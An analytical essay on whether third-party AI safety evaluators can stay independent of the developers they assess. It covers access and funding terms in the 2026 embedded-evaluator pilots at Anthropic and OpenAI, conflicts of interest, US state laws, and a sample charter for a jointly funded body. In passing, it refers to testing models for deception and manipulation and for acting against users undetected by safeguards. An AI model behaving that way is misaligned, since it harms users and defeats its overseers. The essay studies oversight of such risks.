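Epoch now promises to disclose research sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry. Before taking on a partner, it also asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish. It still works with OpenAI, and its plans for 2026 include an audit of FrontierMath's data and a tool for checking solutions to open problems. These changes seem to me a reasonable remedy only if Epoch makes the disclosures before anyone relies on a score.

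### Access without payment

METR's early work shows what an evaluator can miss when its access is informal. Before OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, METR's staff, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested early versions of the model. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes their warning that to judge the model reliably, they would need to experiment on the final version, including fine-tuning it (training it further) themselves. It also quotes a later METR statement that companies had provided non-public access and computing credits, but that METR did not yet have formal arrangements or commitments about access.

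Evaluators had deeper access by 2025. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report that year, Anthropic supplied internal documents, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. Readers could not check this evidence themselves, but METR tried to mark each conclusion that relied on it so they could see where they had to take METR's word.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time, which makes their tests less rigorous and their conclusions less certain. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

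A developer can also choose among evaluators without interfering with their methods. OpenAI describes its independent lab work as open-ended testing, in which outside teams apply their own methods. For GPT-5, it coordinated tests of deception, laboratory planning and hacking, among other subjects. An evaluator may have complete freedom within one of these subjects but be unable to start work on another. If the developer doesn't invite it back after a critical report, the evaluator will find it hard to prove that the report was the reason, because the developer can say its priorities have changed.

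### AEF-1 and the PAAI framework

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, publishes a standard called AEF-1 on the minimum conditions for a credible independent evaluation. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators need:

- technical access, which means at least the ability to put open-ended queries to the model and ideally access to its internals;
- enough computing power to explore and repeat tests;
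- enough time for a thorough assessment;
- autonomy over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results.

AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time and presupposes that the evaluator has enough access for someone to assess. Adan and colleagues' own framework, PAAI (Power, Access, Adequacy, Independence), covers the arrangements that determine whether an evaluator can get and keep such access.

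Power in this framework consists of design authority, which is control over what evaluators test and how, and infrastructure authority, which is control over the computers, data, funding and model access they use. Access covers the terms of use, such as time limits, renewal and restrictions on publishing. Adequacy covers technical rigour and whether a test fits the setting where people will use the model. Independence means much the same as in the first section, and includes being able to test a model aggressively without risking access to it.

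Adan and colleagues screened more than 200 sources to find the twelve African projects discussed in the first section. They sorted the projects into three patterns. In "extractive collaboration", local researchers contribute data or labour to an evaluation that others control. In "dependent innovation", they lead the design but rely on someone else's infrastructure. In "constrained independence", they control the design and at least part of the infrastructure, but lack the resources to expand or sustain the work.

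In three joint exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes, the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models, even though most of the other members came from rich countries. The published record can omit informal contributions, but it suggests that a lack of control over shared evaluations isn't peculiar to Africa, and that a government budget alone doesn't give an institute that control.

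By these definitions, an evaluator who designs tests but must run them inside a developer's offices looks much like dependent innovation. The framework is less useful for detecting dependence on a donor. Adan and colleagues count a philanthropic grant as a resource the evaluator controls, because the donor can't withdraw it at will during the funded period, but they count a provider's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control. That distinction is sensible for a single project, but for a body like Epoch, what happens when the grant ends is more important.

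### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. These "embedded evaluators" would work inside the company, and their job would include checking whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, reporting incidents and examining how it trains its models. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same.

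Anthropic's first named partner was Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. The evaluators will try to make models misbehave, assess whether they act as intended and test their safeguards, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Under the arrangement, Anthropic can also use other evaluators, and Accenture can work for other developers.

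AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year from each, although Anthropic's share need not all go to Accenture. Anthropic said it was paying directly because the work was urgent, and that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources".

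On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators independent. They wrote that AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that its payment should not depend on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business because it has a joint business group with Anthropic. A consultancy of Accenture's size could survive losing Anthropic's evaluation fees more easily than a small nonprofit could, but a critical report could also put the joint business at risk.

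METR's arrangement with Anthropic, announced in October, has stronger protections. METR uses its own funding. Six of its employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly dispute the redactions without revealing the withheld information.

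Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the six evaluators work behind an information barrier inside METR, so even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see their work. Anthropic withholds details of the model's design because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but it says it will generally try to share these details after an internal review when there is a strong reason.

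Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers, and in the lowest, an evaluator does a narrowly defined investigation and needs approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. Anthropic may just want to see whether SecureBio handles dangerous information carefully, but SecureBio now has a reason to avoid annoying the company that will decide whether to move it to a higher tier.

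### OpenAI's pilots and the disputes over them

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported in September that OpenAI had published four subjects and seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense when a report describes a flaw that criminals could exploit, but without a deadline, a developer could use it to hold back an embarrassing report until after a release.

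In November OpenAI announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ considerably from METR's at Anthropic:

| Evaluator and company | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with access roughly like that of the company's risk teams | Anthropic can redact narrow categories but has no veto |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve publication |
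| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, for agreed claims, models and periods | OpenAI can limit the evidence Apollo publishes |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Transluce can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the evaluator's funding and access in unusual detail. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. From early December, Transluce's staff can read the models' raw reasoning and review some of OpenAI's tests for deception and manipulation. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

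OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can say publicly if they mattered. Transluce can also take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report. This gives a body outside OpenAI's management a chance to act on findings about unreleased models, but customers and regulators must rely on the committee to do so. Transluce plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1. The ban on publishing results about internal models seems to conflict with that standard's requirement of autonomy over how results are presented.

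Apollo's agreement also limits which OpenAI employees its team may talk to. Apollo can suggest people, but OpenAI selects them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. Outsiders can't easily tell these motives apart, so Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain its conditions and limitations in public as an essential part of the agreement.

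The other two pilots have different weaknesses. According to thezvi, METR may set its own priorities only within one large training run, though it had also asked to analyse incidents inside the company. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks much like contract work. Such work could still make the models safer, but outsiders should not treat it as an audit.

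thezvi notes, too, that none of the four projects covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first task in Amodei's description of the role. All four teams could do excellent work and leave that question unanswered. This is agenda bias of the kind found in industry-funded medicine, except that here the developer's control over access narrows the questions, even for evaluators who take no fee.

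Critics have focused on the gap between the pilots and Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. These details come from HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which reproduces an NPR report.

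OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Both sides may be right, because a team can see very sensitive material about one training run without learning anything about the decisions around it.

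The argument continued into December, when EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo from definitively establishing whether models might act against users and whether safeguards would detect it. Apollo's reports should show whether that happened if they list the questions the team could not answer.

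### Friends, investors and former colleagues

Evaluators and developers hire from the same small group of people. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this disclosure and argues that METR's staff might have to recuse themselves under the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. He also says that METR is too small and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

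The last point is the strongest because it would still be true if METR's staff had never met anyone from Anthropic. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that a bank can't remove its examiners. METR could keep the staff with the closest social ties to Anthropic off the relevant team.

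David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Its ban doesn't mention investors, and some investors in AI companies have also donated to evaluators. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. He also gave Epoch $600,000 and co-founded the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have brought money to Epoch and METR. A donor with a stake in Anthropic might gain from a lenient report, but Tallinn was funding work on AI risk long before Anthropic existed, and nothing suggests that he has tried to influence an evaluation. Evaluators could still ask large donors to disclose such stakes.

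Staff also move from evaluation bodies to the AI industry. In 2025 Besiroglu and two colleagues left Epoch to found Mechanize, which builds environments for training AI. Mikita Balesni worked at Apollo and Tomek Korbak at Britain's AI Security Institute before they joined OpenAI. An evaluator who hopes for a job at a developer may hesitate to criticise it, but former evaluators inside a company can help outsiders find the right evidence.

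OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Korbak and a third employee in October 2026, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Balesni and Korbak said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, CNBC reported, and Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said that close collaboration with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its work. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees will probably share less with evaluators if they are unsure what they are allowed to say.

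### Which terms address which dependence

The agreements and proposals of 2026 contain at least a partial remedy for most of these problems:

| Dependence | Term that addresses it | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | The evaluator uses its own money, as METR does at Anthropic | Donors can leave |
| Free computing | The evaluator discloses it, as Transluce does | The developer can stop providing it |
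| Access to models and records | The evaluator publishes its requests and the replies, as Transluce plans to | The developer can still refuse |
| Permission to publish | The developer has no veto and can redact only narrow categories | Readers can't judge the missing evidence |
| Conversations with staff | Developers allow private interviews, as METR proposed in October | Employees may still fear dismissal |
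| Personal ties | Evaluators disclose conflicts and observe cooling-off periods | The pool of experts is small |

The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which normally bar people from moving between two organisations for a set time. A cooling-off period of a month would hardly affect anyone's plans, but one of two years might discourage good people from becoming evaluators.

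Renewal has the weakest protection. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a larger assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details, so OpenAI will be able to negotiate them after it has seen how critical the first report is. An agreement could instead fix the dates and minimum access for several assessments before the first one begins, and require the developer to give public reasons if it withdrew. If the agreement also included a notice period, the evaluators would still be working when the developer announced its withdrawal.

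## Conditions for a jointly funded AI evaluation body

The AI companies that admitted outside evaluators in 2026 can still decline to invite them back. If clients paid for the work too, an evaluator would have other supporters when a developer objected to a report, and it could study questions that no developer wants to fund. No prominent AI evaluator works this way yet. For one to stay independent, seven conditions would have to hold, at least roughly:

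- clients with their own money and with interests that differ from the developers';
- income that outlasts a dispute;
- no single payer that the body can't afford to lose;
- access that does not depend on findings;
- enough qualified staff;
- a programme that keeps pace with model releases;
- protection for secrets that developers cannot use to suppress results.

At the end of 2026, the clients exist but rarely pay, and none of the other conditions is reliably met. Contracts and fairly ordinary laws could create most of those conditions.

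### Who the clients are

The Air Force paid for RAND's studies, read them and acted on them. In AI, different organisations often fund, read and act on evaluations. Kalkar and colleagues distinguish companies that develop models from organisations that use them, and they object that most laws and bills on evaluation deal only with developers. In a North American survey they cite, 91% of respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function. These organisations won't learn much about their own use of a model from tests of the model alone. An employer might use the same model to draft emails and to screen job applicants, and perhaps only the screening needs an independent evaluation.

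At least five groups could act as clients:

| Client | Decision it faces | Study it might propose | How its interest could bias the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Whether to restrict a product or order a repair | Whether safeguards still work after an update | It may want to defend an earlier approval |
| Government buyer | What to buy, and on what terms | How often a benefits system wrongly flags claimants | It may already have announced the rollout |
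| Deploying company | Whether to use AI for a task | Error rates in its own workflow | It may have built a product on the model |
| Insurer | Whether to sell cover, and at what price | Which safeguards reduce claims | Alarming results could justify higher premiums |
| The public | Whether to accept AI in schools or clinics | Which people suffer most from its mistakes | Organised groups may speak for everyone else |

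Companies that deploy AI probably have the most money, but each has little reason to spend it on a study that others can read for free. Suppose 500 hospitals would each gain $20,000 from knowing how often a model gives harmful doses for children, and the study costs $1 million. Together they would gain $10 million, but no hospital would pay $1 million for a $20,000 benefit. A purchasing group could fund the study by collecting $2,000 from each.

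Insurers need accurate evidence about AI only if they sell cover for it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments quickly approve or reject insurers' pending requests to exclude AI from their policies. They also want public buyers to require frontier developers to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks, which would give some insurers a reason to pay for evaluations.

The public has the widest interest but no budget of its own. In a Quinnipiac poll that Kalkar and colleagues cite, 86% of Americans supported mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if development slowed. An evaluation body can't use a poll to decide which study to do first, but patients, teachers or disabled people could suggest topics for the share of studies it chooses itself. In a testing framework by Gabriella Waters, one of Kalkar's co-authors, people with disabilities help look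 for faults, and testers try AI tools in homes, workplaces and public spaces. Developers and insurers might never think to propose such a test.

A client that already depends on a model may want it to evaluate well as much as its developer does. The body's clients should therefore include some that have not bought a model yet, or that buy from rival developers.

### When the government both buys and promotes AI

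A government has money and legal power, but it may also want favourable results. Suppose a health ministry has promised that AI will shorten hospital queues. It could spend its entire share of the programme's funding on studying how much time doctors save, and leave others to study the AI's mistakes. It could also press the evaluation body to delay an unfavourable report until the ministry had signed a contract for the AI.

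*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) reports on a workshop where some of the 22 experts saw the appeal of an AI counterpart to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research for governments. They also noted that the panel's need for consensus has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer conservative estimates, and that it has historically understated the pace of climate change. A jointly funded AI body that needed every funder to approve its reports would be open to the same pressure.

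Different parts of one government can have different interests, which can help protect a jointly funded body's independence. Michigan's unemployment agency had to keep its automated system running, while the state's auditor general had to check it. The agency relied on a contractor, FAST Enterprises, for data about the system. According to research that Kalkar and colleagues describe, the agency failed to give the auditor general credible, complete and timely data, which impeded later audits. In a jointly funded body, an audit office and a regulator should each provide part of the government's share, so that the ministry buying the system can't provide all of it. A determined cabinet could still cut all their budgets, but it would be harder for a single minister to quietly steer the programme.

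### Income that survives a dispute

The AI-testing institute in the earlier examples has a serious weakness, because the ministry supplies half of its $20 million annual budget. If the ministry left and replacing its money took two years, the institute would need a reserve of $20 million to avoid cuts. If no payer supplied more than a fifth of the budget, the institute would need at most $8 million to cover the loss of one payer for two years. If payers also had to give a year's notice, $4 million would be enough.

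Funders that would probably withdraw together should count as one. A health ministry, a regulator and a public hospital service may all depend on the same finance minister. Three rival developers are more independent, although all of them might withdraw over a report that embarrassed the whole industry. A new body will struggle to find five large independent funders, so it might start with a higher limit on each funder's share and lower it over several years.

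Existing evaluators mostly depend on a few donors, and Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that the fund administrator they propose does not exist yet. Until a law makes developers pay, the nearest substitute is a contract under which each funder owes several years of payments from the start. If a funder broke the contract, the evaluation body could sue for the unpaid money, which it could not do over a promise to renew funding if all goes well.

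### Access that does not depend on findings

An evaluation body can't secure access with money alone, because access still depends largely on the developer's consent. Clients could give the body some leverage by making access a condition of purchase. The US Air Force did this for the Aerospace Corporation by writing access rights into its contracts with manufacturers. A group of hospitals could refuse to buy a model unless its developer promised the evaluation body several years of access, whatever the findings. Brundage and colleagues want governments to include audit requirements in public procurement, with particularly strong ones for fields such as health and defence. Such contracts work best where the buyers account for a large part of a developer's sales, since a developer with plenty of other customers could turn the hospitals down.

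A law could also apply to those developers. The EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers request data from online platforms if they show that the request is necessary and proportionate. A platform can object and propose another way to meet the need. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a similar procedure for AI, in which an independent arbitrator would make the final decision.

An evaluator could also report, as a valid result, that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. A developer that withheld its logs would then get a published "could not assess" instead of a pass. This would change the developer's behaviour only if clients acted on it. If hospitals bought the model anyway, the developer would lose very little by withholding the logs.

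### Staff and speed

Qualified evaluators are still scarce, and many share friends and ideas about risk with developers' employees. Researchers cited by Kalkar and colleagues warn that this could produce an ideological "monoculture". The Business Software Alliance, a trade group with its own reasons to raise concerns about capacity, also wrote that the AI audit industry was still developing and that audits were costly, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

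Independence rules make the shortage of evaluators worse. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that an organisation should not provide services to a developer and later audit it. This rule is sensible, but it would exclude some of the most experienced firms. Clients can ease the shortage by lending staff from their own fields. A hospital pharmacist, for example, already knows which dosing errors are dangerous and has probably never worked for an AI company. The pharmacist may also learn to test a model faster than an engineer could learn pharmacy.

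Someone also has to check that evaluators are competent. Kalkar and colleagues suggest copying forensic laboratories, which test their staff on cases with known answers. Where possible, the testers would hide these cases among routine work, so that evaluators wouldn't know when to be especially careful. No institution yet certifies AI evaluators in this way.

Evaluations also have to keep up with new models. According to a tracker cited in the same paper, leading developers release a new model about every two months, so a six-month study might be three models behind when it appears. Brundage and colleagues propose periodic deep reviews of things that change slowly (such as a company's safety culture), extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and continuous automated monitoring of the rest. Each finding would list the assumptions it relied on and lapse when one of them stopped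 being true.

Some of the clients' questions would stay relevant for longer. The way busy nurses check a model's advice may change little from one version to the next, so a good study of it could help hospitals for years. A programme that only evaluated new releases would probably neglect such questions, which is another reason to involve clients.

### Secrets and publication

Publication rules have to protect real secrets without letting a developer hide an embarrassing failure. Kalkar and colleagues propose five versions of the findings for different readers:

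- The company and the body that oversees evaluators get the full report. So does a regulator or court if the company has to correct something.
- People who settle a dispute get the parts that bear on it.
- A deploying company learns how the model performs in its own setting, without the developer's trade secrets.
- Policymakers and standards bodies get anonymous patterns from many evaluations.
- The public gets a statement of what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limits.

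The developer would find it hard to suppress a result completely, because someone outside the company always holds the full report. But a regulator that wants the industry to grow might neither act on the report nor release it. The public statement is the best protection against this, provided that neither the developer nor the government can change the overall result.

Jackson and colleagues describe another option, in which an evaluator publishes the general steps by which an AI system might cause harm but gives the detailed estimates only to trusted technical bodies. Workshop participants also wanted a neutral organisation to receive sensitive reports, as NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System does. They said that system was a response to companies' hesitation to share data directly with regulators. Both ideas are still proposals, and nobody has established how much protection developers'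 information needs during an evaluation.

### What current law supplies

The American laws of 2026 mostly set rules for evaluators. They do much less to require anyone to pay for an evaluation or open a system to inspection. The table lists the enacted laws and two voluntary arrangements.

| Measure | Demand for evaluations | Money | Access | Independence rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Weak, through use as evidence in court | None | None | Yes, with criteria due by January 2028 |
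| California AB 1405 | None | Registration fees, for the registry only | None | Yes, for registered auditors |
| Illinois SB 315 | Strong, with yearly audits from 2028 | No pooled fund | Implied by the audit duty | Auditors must be competent and financially independent |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Weak, because companies volunteer | No pooled fund | Up to the company | The state approves the evaluators |
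| EU code of practice | Moderate, for companies that sign | None | "Appropriate" access, without a definition | Evaluators must be external and qualified |
| White House accord | A promise to use an external auditor | Left to the companies | Left to the companies | None that a court can enforce |

California's governor signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs by January 1, 2028. It must consider whether an IVO depends, for its operations or management, on the company it assesses. The law lets that company pay the IVO at "reasonable market rates", as long as the payment does not depend on the results. A developer therefore can't offer a bonus for a clean report, but it can still pay its own evaluator. Gujarat's auditors favoured the plants that hired them because they wanted more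 work, and SB 813 does not remove that incentive. The law also does not stop clients or a pooled fund from paying instead.

Hiring an IVO is voluntary. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant but does not decide the case, so developers have a modest incentive to get one. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes a much stronger incentive in an earlier version of the bill, under which a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise. Without that presumption, fewer developers will want an evaluation, but a lenient evaluation will also protect them less.

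Starting in 2029, the companion law, AB 1405, requires anyone who sells or conducts certain AI audits to be registered with the state. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors can't seek or accept a job with the audited company during the audit. They also can't take an audit if a financial or business interest would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. An earlier version would have banned them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, but they can now start negotiating for one as soon as the audit ends.

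Illinois has created the most demand for independent AI audits. According to Kalkar and colleagues, SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit of catastrophic risks each year from 2028. The auditors must be "financially independent" of frontier companies, but how much this helps depends on whether a developer may still pay the audit fee. Because the audits focus on catastrophic risks, a hospital is unlikely to learn much from them about ordinary dosing errors.

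Connecticut's HB 5222 is more useful for such questions because it covers AI systems, not only the models inside them. The state can approve up to five IVOs for a pilot to assess systems against state risk standards. Companies that pass can get some support for their case in civil lawsuits. A jointly funded body might do well to apply for one of the five places, since it would gain official standing without waiting for a new law.

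The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with parts of the AI Act. The version published in July 2025 calls for qualified outsiders to evaluate developers' most advanced models. A developer can skip this if the model is similar to one already known to be safe enough, or if it searches early and can't find a qualified evaluator. The shortage of evaluators therefore weakens the requirement. The code also calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues point out that there is no consensus on what that means. The Act itself helps deploying companies more, because it requires developers to share some information with businesses that build on their models.

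On September 29, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Kalkar and colleagues regard the accord as an endorsement of self-regulation. It might still help if companies publish the terms on which they hire their auditors, because clients could then ask for better terms.

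The federal proposals had not become law by October 2026. The FRONTIER Act would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would also use federally licensed IVOs and would override some state laws. It would protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. That would make it safer for them to publish unwelcome findings, but it would also protect careless evaluators.

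### Objections to joint funding

Some people would prefer evaluation to be wholly public. A government evaluator can have legal powers to compel access, and it doesn't need to win customers. It is also probably the only kind of body that could run tests using classified information about weapons. But its only funder is the government, which may also be promoting the industry. Kalkar and colleagues add that political shifts, funding restrictions and salary caps can weaken government-run bodies. A country could have both public and jointly funded evaluators, which could check each other's work. A joint body would add much less where a well-funded public evaluator already has legal access and real protection from interference by ministers.

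Another objection is that joint funding could make a weak check look stronger than it is. If a ministry, an insurer and three developers all support a report, readers may assume that one of them examined everything. An evaluator who sees only what the developer chooses to show would be "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them", in a phrase Kalkar and colleagues quote from a Virginia study. Such approval does more harm when a law rewards companies for having it.

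The evaluation body can reduce this danger by stating how much confidence each report deserves. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, evaluators rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. It would help to print the level on the first page and to be willing to report that the evidence was insufficient. Readers should be suspicious of a body that tests secretive companies for years and never reports insufficient evidence.

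Some critics, especially people who fear that AI could cause human extinction, think companies should have to show that a system is safe before they build it. They object that evaluation regimes instead let companies continue until an outsider finds a danger. Testing can reveal a dangerous ability but can't prove that a system has none. Evaluation may also draw money and talent away from campaigns for stricter laws.

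Kalkar and colleagues describe a bill that Anthropic pitched to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning that an AI-enabled biological weapon, cyberattack or loss of control could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. If the evaluators were unsure, the release would presumably go ahead.

However, legislators decide who has the burden of proof, and evaluators can work under either rule. If a law required developers to prove safety first, someone independent would still have to check the proof, as the FDA's reviewers do for new drugs. Some participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested a division of work that would suit such a law, with developers producing the basic risk models and outside evaluators validating, challenging or extending them. The critics' complaint is therefore strongest where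 no such law exists, as in most places today. A joint body there can refuse to call any system safe, but this doesn't answer the worry about diverted effort. Whether the body diverts effort depends on what the same people and donors would otherwise have done, which is very hard to know.

### An illustrative charter

This charter is an invented example for the institute that tests medical AI. It assumes the institute has found more funders, and it uses the shares from the earlier example.

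1. **Purpose.** The institute evaluates AI systems that hospitals use or may buy. It does not certify any system as safe.
2. **Clients.** Hospitals, insurers and the government share the clients' part of the programme. The audit office and the medicines regulator together fill at least half of the government's portion. Patients' groups may propose own-initiative studies.
3. **Payers.** From the fifth year, no payer supplies more than a fifth of the institute's income. Organisations under common control count as one payer.
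4. **Withdrawal.** Payers commit for four years and must give a year's notice before leaving. The institute keeps a reserve equal to its largest payer's yearly contribution.
5. **Programme.** Clients fill 30% of the programme, developers 30% and the institute 25%. The other 15% pays for replication and incidents. If income falls, every share shrinks in proportion.
6. **Access.** Participating hospitals buy only from developers that accept the institute's access terms. These last three years, whatever the findings, and developers must keep each tested version available until the report appears. An arbitrator settles disputes within 30 days.
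7. **Missing evidence.** If a developer withholds something essential, the institute reports that it could not assess the system. Hospitals treat this as a failure to meet their purchasing requirements.
8. **Publication.** The regulator and the audit office receive every full report. The institute publishes the overall result within 60 days of finishing a study. Developers may ask the arbitrator to remove specific secrets, but not the result.
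9. **Staff.** Nobody evaluates a company in which they or their close relatives hold shares. The institute sells no advice to developers, and its evaluators wait a year before joining a company they have assessed.
10. **Expiry.** Each report names the version and setting it covers, and lists the changes that would make it out of date.

Article 6 would be the hardest to keep, because hospitals would have to be willing to go without a popular model, perhaps while their competitors use it. A ministry could test that willingness by trying the charter with one group of hospitals and one kind of software before asking for a national law.
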